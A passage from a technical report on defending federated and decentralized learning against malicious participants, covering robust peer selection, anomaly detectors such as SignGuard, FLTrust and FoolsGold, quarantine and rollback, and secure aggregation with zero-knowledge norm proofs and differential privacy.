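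If the share of attackers stays constant, $s$ has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of peers, $n$, so the total number of messages grows as $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$. In a simulation of the draws without any training, 30 pulls per peer were enough to keep an honest majority for 200 rounds in a network of 100,000 peers with 10% attackers. The binomial formula suggests that such a run has about a 7% chance of giving at least one honest peer a bad draw.

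The convergence proof, however, requires more than an honest majority. It requires the aggregation rule's robustness constant $\kappa$ to be below 1/6. When $f$ of the $n$ models a peer combines come from attackers, no rule has a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, so attackers must supply fewer than one in eight of those models. In the experiments they supplied up to 44%, so the results are encouraging evidence for a case that the theory doesn't cover.

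### When attackers choose the partners

El Mrini and colleagues assume that every peer can contact every other and choose evenly among them. In a real gossip network, peers learn addresses from one another, and attackers can flood this exchange with their own addresses. They may become neighbours of nearly everyone, or surround one peer so that it hears from no honest peer (an eclipse attack). *GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) defends both the choice of partners and the averaging.

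Each GRANITE peer remembers every address it has received. To fill a place on its list of neighbours, it scores these addresses with a random function and picks the one with the best score. It changes the function regularly to get new neighbours. Repeating an address doesn't change its score, so attackers gain nothing by flooding a peer that already has all their addresses.

The attackers' advantage is greatest at the start, when a peer may know all of them but few honest peers. In a network of 300 peers with 90 attackers, suppose a peer starts with 60 random addresses, 42 of them honest. In the worst case it learns all 90 attackers' addresses immediately, so attackers make up 68% of the peers it knows. That share falls to 43% after 20 rounds and 34% after 50, approaching the true share of 30%, according to Belal and colleagues' formula for the growth of the peer's honest contacts. In their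 simulations, the attackers' share of a peer's actual neighbours fell close to the true share in about 20 rounds.

The peer uses this estimate to decide how many models its aggregation rule should treat as suspect. With 20 neighbours, an estimated attacker share of 10% and an accepted failure chance of 1 in 1,000, that number is 12. This is very cautious, because seven would be enough according to the binomial formula. At a share of 30% and the same failure chance, GRANITE's formula gives slightly more than 19, and the method caps it at 19, all but one of the neighbours. The threshold can't adapt at that level, so most of the protection probably comes from the choice of partners.

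Belal and colleagues tested GRANITE on handwritten digits and shopping records, using 300 peers with 20 neighbours each. They compared it with BASALT, an existing method for choosing partners under attack that keeps no such history. When 10% of peers used inner product manipulation, GRANITE reached an F1 score of 93% on the digits, and BASALT reached 91% when peers ignored all but one neighbour's model. With 30% attackers, training collapsed under BASALT, and after 40 rounds 60% of its honest peers were outside the largest group whose members could all reach one another. GRANITE kept the honest peers connected and, in most tests, came close to the score reached without attackers. On the shopping records, with 30% of peers using inner product manipulation, only GTS, not CS+, maintained a strong score.

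GRANITE used up to nine times fewer links than theory requires, but the theoretical figure assumes a worst case in which every attacker is a neighbour of every honest peer. GRANITE also has no proof of convergence. It needs an upper limit on the number of attackers and assumes that they cannot create Sybils, which would fill a peer's memory with false addresses.

### Identifying a lying neighbour

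Clipping limits a malicious neighbour's influence in each round but leaves it connected. A peer could instead try to identify malicious neighbours and disconnect them, but the result depends on what it accepts as evidence.

The simplest sign that a received model may be faulty or malicious is its distance from the peer's own model. A method by Fang and colleagues (2024) rejects any model that is too far away, using a limit that changes during training. Belal and colleagues note that the method does not need an estimate of the number of attackers, but that its limit needs careful tuning for each task and that it assumes a dense network in which each peer is linked to half of the others.

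A peer can also test its neighbours' models on its own data, as Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021. This works only when everyone's data come from the same source, as He and colleagues point out. A hospital that treats adults would find that a children's hospital's model performs badly on its data, and might cut off an honest neighbour.

Digital signatures can prove that a peer equivocated. If peer 3 in the triangle at the start of this section has to sign its messages, peers 1 and 2 can compare what they received, and two signed messages from the same round with different values prove that peer 3 lied. But a liar that sends the same false model to everyone creates no such contradiction. According to He and colleagues, the number of messages that systems of this kind need grows with the square of the network's size, and every peer must have a unique identity that all the others know. They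 consider this impossible on general networks, where peers know only their neighbours.

Cutting off a real attacker lowers $b$ without affecting the honest part of the network, but cutting off an honest peer by mistake lowers $\mu_2$. In the network of two groups of 13, $\mu_2$ is twice the number of links each peer has to the other group. If every peer wrongly cut one of its eight links to the other group, $\mu_2$ would fall from 16 to 14, and the maximum number of Byzantine neighbours that any rule could be guaranteed to tolerate would fall from seven to six. In the dumbbell, one mistaken cut would separate the honest groups. An attacker could provoke such a mistake by equivocating to push an honest peer's model away from its neighbours' models until they reject it. A peer whose only evidence is distance should therefore clip a suspicious neighbour's model and keep the link. It should disconnect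 permanently only when it has proof, such as two conflicting signed messages.

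## Detecting and quarantining anomalous updates

Robust aggregation limits how far a false update can move the model, but the sender can try again in the next round. A server that sees every update can also look for senders whose updates are anomalous, exclude them, and undo damage they have already done.

Detecting and quarantining anomalous updates takes six steps. The server measures some property of each update, compares the result with a baseline for honest updates, and flags any update beyond a threshold. It then acts on the flag, reviews the decision before doing anything permanent, and repairs the model if faulty or malicious updates got through. Detection methods differ mainly in what they measure and in their baseline, and every baseline depends on an assumption about how honest participants behave.

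### Length and signs

An update's length is the easiest property to measure. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, describe a filter called SignGuard, which compares each gradient's length with the median for the round. In their tests it kept gradients between 0.1 and 3 times the median length. The lower limit is loose because short gradients do little harm.

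Attackers can easily pass a length test, so SignGuard also counts how many entries of each gradient are positive, negative and zero. The counts target the A Little Is Enough attack, in which every attacker sends the honest mean with each entry shifted by a small fraction of that entry's standard deviation. Suppose the honest values have a standard deviation of 0.1 in every entry, with a mean of 0.02 in half the entries and −0.02 in the rest. Attackers who subtract 0.03 everywhere send −0.01 and −0.05. Their vector is closer to the honest mean than a typical honest gradient is, so a rule based on distance would favour it. But all its entries are negative, while only about half of an honest gradient's entries are.

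The server computes these proportions on a random tenth of the entries, groups gradients with similar proportions, and keeps the largest group. It then clips the gradients that pass both tests to the median length and averages them. This assumes that most clients are honest and that honest clients' gradients have similar proportions of signs.

Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard on small photographs with 50 clients, ten of them attackers. Against the attack called A Little Is Enough, it dropped every false gradient and 4.7% of the honest ones. When the attackers reversed their gradients, it caught only 61% of the false ones and dropped 31% of the honest ones. Positive and negative gradient entries are about equally common in that network, so reversing them hardly changes the proportion of each. A variant that also compares gradient directions caught 90% of the reversed gradients, but it dropped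 21% to 24% of the honest ones under every attack tested.

### Direction against a trusted update

The server can avoid relying on an honest majority if it has a baseline of its own. In FLTrust, a method that Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, the server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and computes its own update $g_0$ from it each round. Every client's update $g_i$ gets a trust score, the cosine of its angle to $g_0$, with negative values set to zero:

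$$t_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i.$$

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (3, 4) and (−10, 0). Their trust scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The second client's vector shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), the third client's gets no weight, and the weighted average is (0.71, 0.69).

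A hundred root examples were enough for FLTrust in most of the tests. On handwritten digits, a model trained on those examples alone had an error rate of 21%, and using the clients' updates through FLTrust reduced it to 5%. The error rate stayed at roughly 5% under the attacks tried, even when as many as 90% of clients were malicious. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error for any number of malicious clients, but the proof requires a strongly convex loss and assumes that the root data and all the clients' data come from the same source.

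The root data therefore has to resemble the clients' data. When 60% of the root examples showed the same digit and clients held similar data, the error rate was 5% without attackers, but one of the attacks raised it to 89%. An operator who tested the system only without attackers would not notice the problem. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard to create a dataset of this kind. If those employees write mostly in one language, updates from honest users who write in another may be nearly perpendicular to the server's and receive almost no weight.

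### Similarity between senders

Attackers who share a goal tend to send similar updates. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, use this similarity in a defence called FoolsGold. They demonstrate the threat with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. One Sybil that labels 1s as 7s makes the model misread 36% of 1s as 7s. Two Sybils raise this to 96%, because they outweigh the only honest client that has any 1s.

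FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over all rounds, which smooths out the noise from random batches, and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. It then reduces the weight of clients whose totals closely resemble another client's. In simplified form, a client's weight is 1 minus its highest cosine similarity with any other client. Two Sybils with a similarity of 0.98 would each get a weight of 0.02, and an honest client whose closest match is 0.3 would get 0.7. The server doesn't need to know how many Sybils there are, and adding more of them doesn't help the attacker.

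Most defences work less well when honest clients' data differ, but FoolsGold depends on those differences. Two clinics with nearly identical patients look like Sybils. A lone attacker's update resembles no other, so it keeps its full weight. Attackers who send unrelated random vectors also keep theirs. This probably explains why, in *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026), an image classifier with ten classes scored 10.4% under FoolsGold, about the same as guessing, when a fifth of clients sent random noise. Under the trimmed mean, it scored 71.6%.

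*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adds that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server must store a vector for each client.

### Clusters

A clustering method sorts updates into groups and then selects which groups to keep. The simplest version always makes two groups and keeps the larger one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that this discards honest updates in rounds without an attack and keeps the false ones whenever attackers are in the majority.

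FLAME, a defence against backdoors, groups updates by direction using HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that finds however many dense groups there are and sets isolated points aside. It accepts only a group that contains more than half of the updates, then clips those updates and adds random noise to their average to weaken any backdoor that got through. Mahdavi and colleagues warn that clipping too hard can suppress honest clients with unusual data and that the noise can slow convergence.

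DeepSight, another defence against backdoors, estimates how varied the data behind each update was. The last layer of a classifier has a separate set of weights for each label, and training on examples of one label changes that label's weights most, so the server can estimate whether a client trained on many labels or only a few. A client planting a backdoor usually trains on many examples with the label it wants the model to produce, which makes its data look unusually uniform. DeepSight groups similar updates and rejects a group if enough of its updates appear to come from uniform data. This assumes that most honest clients have varied data, but a specialist hospital may see mainly one disease.

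Density is an unreliable sign of honesty, because honest updates may be widely scattered while coordinated false ones form a tight group. EnCAgg therefore requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. The server reduces each update to its components along the two directions of greatest variation, clusters the results, and uses the known honest clients to identify the honest group. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of that group, so that nearby honest outliers can join it in a second round of clustering. The known honest clients serve the same purpose as the root dataset in FLTrust. Like the spectral filters described earlier, EnCAgg works only if the attack shows up in the directions it keeps.

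### A sender's own history

If the same clients return every round, the server can compare each one with its own past. FLDetector, published in 2022, predicts a client's next gradient from its previous one:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

Here $w_t$ is the model in round $t$, and $H$ is the server's estimate of the curvature of the loss, calculated from recent changes in the model and in the combined gradient.

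The two clients in the client drift example have losses $2w^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$, so their average curvature is 2.5. At $w = 2$ the second client's gradient is −8. If the model moves to 2.1, the server predicts a gradient of $-8 + 2.5 \times 0.1 = -7.75$. The client sends −7.9, so the prediction error is 0.15. For an attacker that sent −8 in the first round and +8 in the second, the error would be 15.75. The server averages each client's errors over several rounds into a suspicion score. If the scores form clearly separate groups, it removes the clients in the group with the higher scores.

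FLDetector assumes that honest updates change smoothly, which requires small steps and fairly large batches. It also needs clients that take part repeatedly, so it suits hospitals better than phones. A client that trains steadily on wrongly labelled data is in principle as predictable as an honest one, so FLDetector may miss it.

The server can also keep a smaller history, using one number per client. In Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu's *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), each client reports its training loss along with its update. The server flags a client if its loss changes sharply from one round to the next, or hardly changes while still high. A sharp change may indicate poisoning, and a loss that stays high may indicate a client that isn't really training.

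The server cannot check the reported loss, so an attacker can send a false update with an ordinary loss value. The evidence is also thin. With five clients, one of them malicious, the method reached 84% accuracy on handwritten digits after 20 rounds, against 41% for FedAvg. The malicious client attacked by misreporting its loss, which could not by itself have lowered FedAvg's accuracy because FedAvg doesn't use reported losses. Bhaskar and colleagues do not explain the difference in accuracy.

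### Setting the threshold

After scoring each update, the server has to choose a limit above which an update counts as anomalous. A fixed limit works badly because updates shrink and change direction as training progresses. Most methods therefore set the limit relative to the other scores in the same round.

The mean and standard deviation are a poor basis for setting the limit above which an update is flagged, because outliers distort both. Suppose seven updates score 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20. The mean is 6.1 and the standard deviation is 5.8, so a limit of three standard deviations above the mean is 23.5, and the 20 passes. The median is 4, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, is 1. A limit of three MADs above the median is therefore 7, which flags only the 20.

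If honest scores follow a bell curve, a limit of 2.5 MADs flags about 4.6% of them, a limit of 3 flags 2.1%, and a limit of 5 flags 0.04%. Real scores rarely follow the curve so closely, so an operator can measure the false-alarm rate more reliably in a pilot with trusted participants, if some of them have unusual data. Raising the limit flags fewer honest clients but also lets attackers send more anomalous updates without being flagged.

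Mahdavi and colleagues' method, TinyGuard, uses a limit of this kind. It reduces each update to a short list of statistics called a fingerprint. The fingerprint includes the update's length, the share of that length in each layer, the skewness, and the number of entries near zero. Each update's score is the distance between its fingerprint and the median fingerprint. This takes far less computation than comparing every pair of updates, and it assumes that honest updates have similar statistics even when they point in different directions.

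The published results leave some doubt about how well the method detects attackers. When a fifth of clients reversed their gradients, the reported precision stayed at about 0.80 as the limit rose from 2.5 to 10 MADs, although such a large change should affect which clients the server flags. A detector that flagged nobody would classify exactly 80% of these clients correctly, so the figure may measure something other than precision. The trained model's accuracy under this attack is 95.3% in one set of results and 67.8% in another. Detection may be poor because the formula doesn't put the statistics on a common scale. The largest one, the sum of the entries' absolute values, therefore dominates the distance, and reversing an update leaves that sum unchanged.

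### Why most flagged devices may be honest

Suppose 10 of 1,000 devices are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious devices and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 9.5 malicious devices and 49.5 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 16% of the 59 flagged devices are malicious.

The detector has not malfunctioned. Honest devices are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers nearly all the attackers. The same detector gives very different results in other systems:

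| Participants | Malicious | Malicious flagged | Honest flagged | Share of flagged that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The last row uses the share of compromised devices that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered the practical maximum for model poisoning. Most experiments resemble the second row, which makes detectors seem more dependable than they would be in a large fleet. In SignGuard's test against the A Little Is Enough attack, about 84% of the gradients it dropped were malicious. If only 1% of participants were attackers and the error rates stayed the same, that figure would be 18%.

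To make 90% of the flagged devices malicious in the 1,000-device example, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% while still detecting as many malicious devices. Alternatively, the server could wait for more evidence before expelling a device. If it expelled devices at their first flag and false alarms occurred at random, it would lose half its honest devices within 14 rounds. If it instead required three flags in five rounds, it would expel nearly all ten malicious devices and only about one honest one.

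That calculation assumes that a device's false alarms are independent from round to round. But often the same devices set off the alarm every time because their owners write in a rare dialect or have an uncommon illness. If the 5% always consists of the same 50 or so devices, the three-flag rule expels all of them, and the malicious share of expelled devices stays near 16%. Repeated checks let the server distinguish bad luck from a persistent difference, but not an attack from unusual data. Most phones also take part too rarely for the server to collect five results from each.

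An operator should therefore not let a statistical detector expel participants automatically. The operator should also track which groups of users the detector flags, if this can be done without invading their privacy, because a model whose training regularly excludes the same group's updates will serve that group badly.

### What to do with a flagged update

Khan and colleagues classify defences by whether they filter, reweight or modify updates. An operator can also act against the sender, but longer-lasting actions should require stronger evidence.

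| Action | Reasonable evidence | Cost if the sender was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one update | A single flag | Its data misses one round |
| Reduce its weight | A single flag, or a weak signal | Its data counts for less |
| Hold it for review | A flag on a client with scarce data | Delay, and the update may go out of date |
| Suspend the sender | Repeated flags from different kinds of signal | Its data is missing until it returns |
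| Expel the sender | Proof, such as a fake device or a confirmed break-in | Its data is gone for good |

The server can drop an update or reduce its weight even when updates are anonymous, as in SignGuard's setting, but it can't suspend or expel a sender it can't identify. Dropping an update by mistake does little harm in a large fleet if false alarms are random, since the next round will include other devices with similar data. But in a group of ten hospitals, each false alarm removes a tenth of the participants.

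Reducing an anomalous update's weight is gentler than discarding it, but it also needs a limit on the update's norm, because an attacker can otherwise cancel a tenfold cut in weight by sending an update with ten times the norm.

Quarantining an update gives the operator time to investigate. Without access to the client's data, the operator can still check whether the app is genuine and up to date, whether many flagged devices share an address, and whether a sensor has failed. If the server has trusted examples, it can compare the model's loss on them with and without the update, a test that Khan and colleagues call loss-based rejection. By the time the operator clears the update, the model has usually changed, so the server should ask for a fresh update instead of applying the old one.

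Suspended clients need a way to be reinstated. Bhaskar and colleagues use a counter, which the server sets to a fixed number $M$ when it flags a client and lowers by one after each clean round. The client has a reduced weight until the counter reaches zero. This stops an attacker from regaining its influence after a single round of good behavior, but it also prolongs the effect of every false alarm. An honest client with a 5% chance of being flagged in each round would spend 40% of its rounds at reduced weight if $M$ were 10, and 23% if $M$ were 5.

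During a full suspension, the server can keep collecting and scoring the client's updates without using them, so the client can show that its fault has gone before it regains any influence. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the client may be an attacker, because attackers may send honest updates in some rounds to gain trust, as EnCAgg's threat model assumes. The operator can allow for this by readmitting clients at a low weight and lengthening each further suspension. If a review finds that unusual data caused the flags, the operator should change the baseline, for instance by adding similar examples to the root dataset. Otherwise, the client will soon be quarantined again.

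### Rolling back and retraining

By the time the server identifies an attacker, it may have used the attacker's updates for hundreds of rounds. It can't repair the model by subtracting them, because the honest updates that followed were computed on the damaged model. Suppose a one-weight model has reached its best value, 0, when an attacker pushes it to 5. With a loss of $\tfrac12 w^2$ and a step size of 0.1, ten honest rounds bring the weight back to 1.74. Subtracting the attacker's 5 at that point would move it to −3.26, farther from the best value than before.

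A rollback returns the model to a checkpoint, a copy saved before the first false update. The server needs regular checkpoints and a log of which clients contributed to each round. It must also save and restore other state that carries over between rounds, such as FedAdam's running averages or SCAFFOLD's correction terms, which may still contain the attacker's influence if only the model is restored. Saving a checkpoint every 50 rounds takes little storage, but a rollback then discards up to 50 rounds of good work from before the attack, as well as everything since it began. Devices that received the damaged model also need the repaired one.

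If the attacker took part from the beginning, no checkpoint is clean. The server can retrain from scratch without the attacker, which gives a reliable result but takes as much communication and computation as the first run. Some of the original phones may no longer be available to take part again.

FedRecover reduces this cost by reusing the old updates. According to Khan and colleagues, it is the only method in their classification that repairs a model after training by estimating what honest updates would have been. The server starts again from the initial model without the identified attackers. In each round, it estimates what client $i$ would have sent to the recovered model $\hat w_t$ from what it actually sent to the original model $\bar w_t$:

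$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = \bar g_i^{\,t} + H_i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t).$$

The estimate of a client's update in the recovery run uses the same idea as FLDetector, but corrects for the difference between two training runs instead of two rounds. Suppose a client's loss is $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$, with curvature 1. In some round of the original run, $w$ was 5 and the client sent the gradient −5. In the same round of the recovery run, $w$ is 3. The estimate is −5 + 1 × (3 − 5) = −7, which is exactly the gradient the client would have computed.

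In a neural network, the curvature changes and the server has only a rough approximation of it, so errors build up. The server therefore requests real updates from clients in the first few rounds, at regular intervals after that, whenever an estimate looks abnormal, and at the end. Clients do no work in the other rounds.

FedRecover needs the global model and every client's update from every round. With 100 clients, 1,000 rounds and four bytes per weight, the updates take up 400 gigabytes for a model with a million weights and 400 terabytes for one with a billion. Storing them also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who stole the archive might be able to infer some of the clients' data.

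The recovery depends on an accurate list of attackers. If the list wrongly includes an honest hospital, the new model loses everything learned from that hospital's patients. The new model will incorporate the stored updates of any attacker the list omits.

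## Checking updates that must stay private

The rules and detectors described so far need individual updates, which can reveal a lot about the data behind them, such as which words someone typed. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a version designed for phones. With a keyboard model, the sum shows that at least one person typed a certain word, but not who. The server therefore has no individual updates to compare, quarantine or store for a later recovery.

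### How masks cancel in the sum

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every entry of the update. One client adds the mask to its entry and the other subtracts it from its own. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely. In this example with three clients and one entry, they wrap around at 100.

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
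|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +40 + 75 | 120, which wraps to 20 |
| 2 | 7 | −40 + 18 | −15, which wraps to 85 |
| 3 | 9 | −75 − 18 | −84, which wraps to 16 |

The server adds 20, 85 and 16 to get 121, which wraps to 21. This is the sum of 5, 7 and 9, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

Suppose client 3 is malicious and uses 60 as its update instead of 9. It sends 67 instead of 16, but either number would look random to the server. The sum becomes 72. The server may notice that 72 is too high, but any of the three clients could be responsible.

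Phones that disconnect complicate the scheme. If client 3 never sends its value, the masks it shares with other clients stay in the sum, and the server gets 5 instead of 12. Clients therefore split their secrets into shares beforehand and give them to one another, so that a large enough group can reconstruct the masks of a client that drops out. But the client might only be late, and the server could then use the reconstructed masks to read its update. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask. The other clients will help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its private mask, but never both.

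Secure aggregation is light enough to run on phones. With 1,024 clients and about a million weights, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks, and the protocol still works if a third of the clients drop out. In later versions, each client shares masks with only a few others, which, according to *DisAgg* (2026), reduces the server's workload from order $N^2$ to order $N \log N$ for $N$ clients. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the original protocol to protect clients from a curious server, but they assumed that clients follow it, so it does not protect the model from malicious clients.

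### Proving that an update is short

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce norm clipping on masked updates. Each client sends a commitment to every entry of its update, which hides the number and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can still compute the sum of the updates because it can add commitments without opening them. The client also proves that the committed numbers stay within a limit, and the server discards the update if the proof fails.

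The limit can apply to each entry or to the length of the whole update. A proof about length alone would not be enough, because numbers wrap around. In the example above, an entry of 10 would add nothing to the computed length, because its square, 100, wraps to 0. RoFL clients therefore also prove that each entry is small.

These proofs take a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update with 262,000 entries, a fast machine needs over two and a half minutes to produce them and a weaker one needs about eight. The server spends another 19 to 20 seconds on each client. The upload grows to 51 MB when the proofs enforce a limit on entries and 75 MB when they enforce a limit on length, 48 and 72 times the size of a plain update.

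Checking a random sample of entries saves most of the computation when the limit applies to each entry. The server chooses the sample after the client has committed, so the client cannot prepare for it. If 0.5% of the entries break the limit, about 3,700 random checks will miss them all only once in 100 million times. A single oversized entry among 262,000, however, would escape the same sample almost 99% of the time. Sampling doesn't work for a limit on length, since one unchecked entry could wrap around, so Lycklama and colleagues compress the update instead. They measured the effect on an image classifier with 273,000 weights and 48 clients:

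| Check | Time per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation with no check | 21 seconds | 86% |
| Limit on every entry | 37 minutes (extrapolated) | 85% |
| Limit on a sample of entries | 131 seconds | 85% |
| Limit on length | 38 minutes (extrapolated) | 85% |
| Limit on length, compressed update | 208 seconds | 82% |

RoFL also detects clients whose masks don't cancel, but it then abandons the round and starts again with other clients. An attacker that the server selects often could use this to stall training.

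Newer systems enforce similar limits. *Armadillo* (2025) supports both kinds, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients scale every update to a standard length and prove that they did so. *PRECAD* (2021) avoids computationally heavy proofs by splitting each update between two servers, which together check its length without seeing the update itself. The two servers must not collude, and Lycklama and colleagues heard from companies that such an arrangement is hard to set up.

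### What a length limit leaves open

A limit on an update's length does not restrict its direction. Suppose the limit is 5, nine honest clients send (3, 4), and an attacker sends (−3, −4). The attacker's update also has length 5, so it passes the same proof as the others. It does little harm here because the mean, (2.4, 3.2), points the same way as the honest updates and is only 20% shorter.

The attacker does better on entries that honest clients leave unchanged. If a third entry matters only for a rare kind of input, the nine honest clients send 0 for it. An attacker that sends (0, 0, 5) then moves the mean of that entry by 0.5 every round, and the honest updates don't reverse the change.

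Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on update length in experiments with handwritten digits. With no limit, one client among 30 could plant a backdoor in a single round by making its update 30 times as long. A limit of 1.5 times the median length stopped this. The attacker then took part in every round and tried to make the model read 7s as 1s. It succeeded on fewer than 10% of ordinary 7s, but on 7s written in the European style, which are rare in the data, its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. The researchers think an attacker is unlikely to take part this often in a large fleet of phones, but a hospital in a small consortium takes part in nearly every round.

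### Broader checks on hidden updates

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server apply any public test that can be written as additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes, into shares for the other clients. These clients verify the proof together, but no small group of them can read the update. Malicious verifiers may report false results, but the shares contain enough redundancy for the server to correct them if fewer than about a third of clients are malicious. The server then removes the updates that fail and adds up the rest, so one bad client can't force it to abandon the round. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds.

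Such a test could check direction by having the server publish a trusted update of its own, as in FLTrust, and requiring every client's update to make an acute angle with it. Attackers would see the trusted update too and could craft updates that fall just inside the permitted angle. EIFFeL also tests each update separately, so it cannot run the median or Krum, which compare clients with one another.

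Secure multiparty computation can make these comparisons. Several parties hold random-looking shares of every update, compute on the shares, and reveal only the final result. Adding shared numbers is easy, but comparing or sorting them takes many messages, and most robust rules depend on comparisons. *SLVR* (2025) uses this approach to compute the median length of the updates and compare each update's length with a multiple of that median. It also measures how each update changes the model's accuracy on other clients' validation data, which can expose a harmful update of normal length.

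Some systems save work by revealing part of the calculation. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, BREA, which computes the distances between updates in secret, then shows those distances to the server so it can run Multi-Krum. The server never sees an update, but it learns which clients have similar data.

### Trusted hardware

*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) lists trusted computing as an alternative to multiparty computation. The server uses a processor with a sealed area of memory that is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running there, so clients can check the program before sending it their encrypted updates.

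In principle, the sealed program can run any rule or detector in this report, because it can read every update in full. Clients have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the server's operator, and a single flaw in the chip could expose all their updates at once. The program must also limit what it reports, because giving the operator a detailed reason for every flag would leak some of the information the program is meant to protect.

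### Inspecting group sums

A compromise that takes less computation is to divide clients into random groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group means. Touat and colleagues cite a system called SHARE that does this. It needs no proofs, but it has the same weakness as bucketing. With 100 clients in 20 groups of five, ten attackers in separate groups are enough to corrupt half the group means.

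Groups also make an attacker harder to notice. In a group of five, a false update moves the mean by only a fifth as much. Honest group means also vary less, by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, which partly offsets this, so an attacker can deviate about 2.2 times as far as it could alone before its group stands out as much as it would have.

If the server quarantines a suspicious group, it holds back up to four honest clients along with the attacker. It can narrow down the suspects by forming new groups each round. A given honest client has only a 4% chance of sharing the attacker's group, so after two rounds usually only the attacker has been in both suspicious groups. But if clients' updates change slowly, the server can also estimate individual updates by comparing the sums of many overlapping groups. Larger groups protect privacy better but make attackers harder to find.

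### Noise that hides attackers

Even the sum of the updates, or the finished model, can reveal something about the training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. Under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy and requires more noise. Some systems protect all of one client's records together instead of a single record.

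If clients don't trust the server, each must add noise to its update before sending it, which makes honest updates differ more from one another. Suppose 100 honest values for one weight have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A false value that differs from the honest mean by 2 was 20 standard deviations away before the noise and is about two away after it. The guarantee of a robust aggregation rule also weakens, because the squared error it permits is proportional to the variance of the honest values, which has grown 101-fold.

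Adding the noise after averaging would avoid this. Changing one client's value changes the mean of 100 values by only a hundredth as much, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would protect the client from anyone who sees only the mean as well as the noise clients add themselves. Even after most of the clients' noise cancels, what remains in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as much.

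Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, prove that participants who hide their data from a curious server must give up some accuracy. With $n$ participants holding $m$ examples each, $f$ attackers and a model with $d$ weights, the error of any private and robust algorithm is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right),$$

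leaving out logarithmic factors. They prove this for the task of estimating a mean with fairly strict privacy.

The term with $d$ is the error that privacy adds even without attackers. The term with $G^2$, the limit on how much honest gradients differ, is the error that robustness adds even without noise. The middle term is the extra error from having both. If every participant collects twice as many examples, the two terms that involve privacy fall to a quarter, but the $G^2$ term stays the same.

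The middle term is $f/d$ times the privacy term, so it is negligible for a model with a million weights and ten attackers, but only under a suitable aggregation rule. For the median, the known upper bound on this term is $d$ times larger, or ten times the privacy term in this example. Allouah and colleagues match the lower bound for strongly convex losses with a rule that finds the $n - f$ updates whose greatest variation in any direction is smallest. The rule has to check every group of that size, the kind of search Krum was designed to avoid.

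The trade-off between privacy and robustness depends on the assumption that the server may try to infer private data from the updates. Allouah and colleagues cite research showing that privacy can improve robustness and vice versa when a trusted server sees the original updates and only the published model needs protection.

### Giskard: a private median without a server

Touat and colleagues try to get the benefit of adding noise late without a trusted server. Their protocol, Giskard, published in June 2026, lets peers compute a coordinate-wise median without revealing their updates. It randomly assigns peers to small committees arranged in a tree, and the committees compute the median together, whereas peers in ordinary gossip average with their neighbours.

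Giskard finds the median by binary search instead of sorting. Suppose seven peers hold the gradients from the earlier example, −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the permitted range is −16 to 16. The committees first count how many values are 0 or less. Two are, fewer than the four needed for a majority, so the median is above 0. They then count how many are 8 or less. All seven are, so the median is at most 8. Each count halves the range, and after ten the median lies between 0.969 and 1. Giskard returns the midpoint, 0.984, close to the true median of 1.0.

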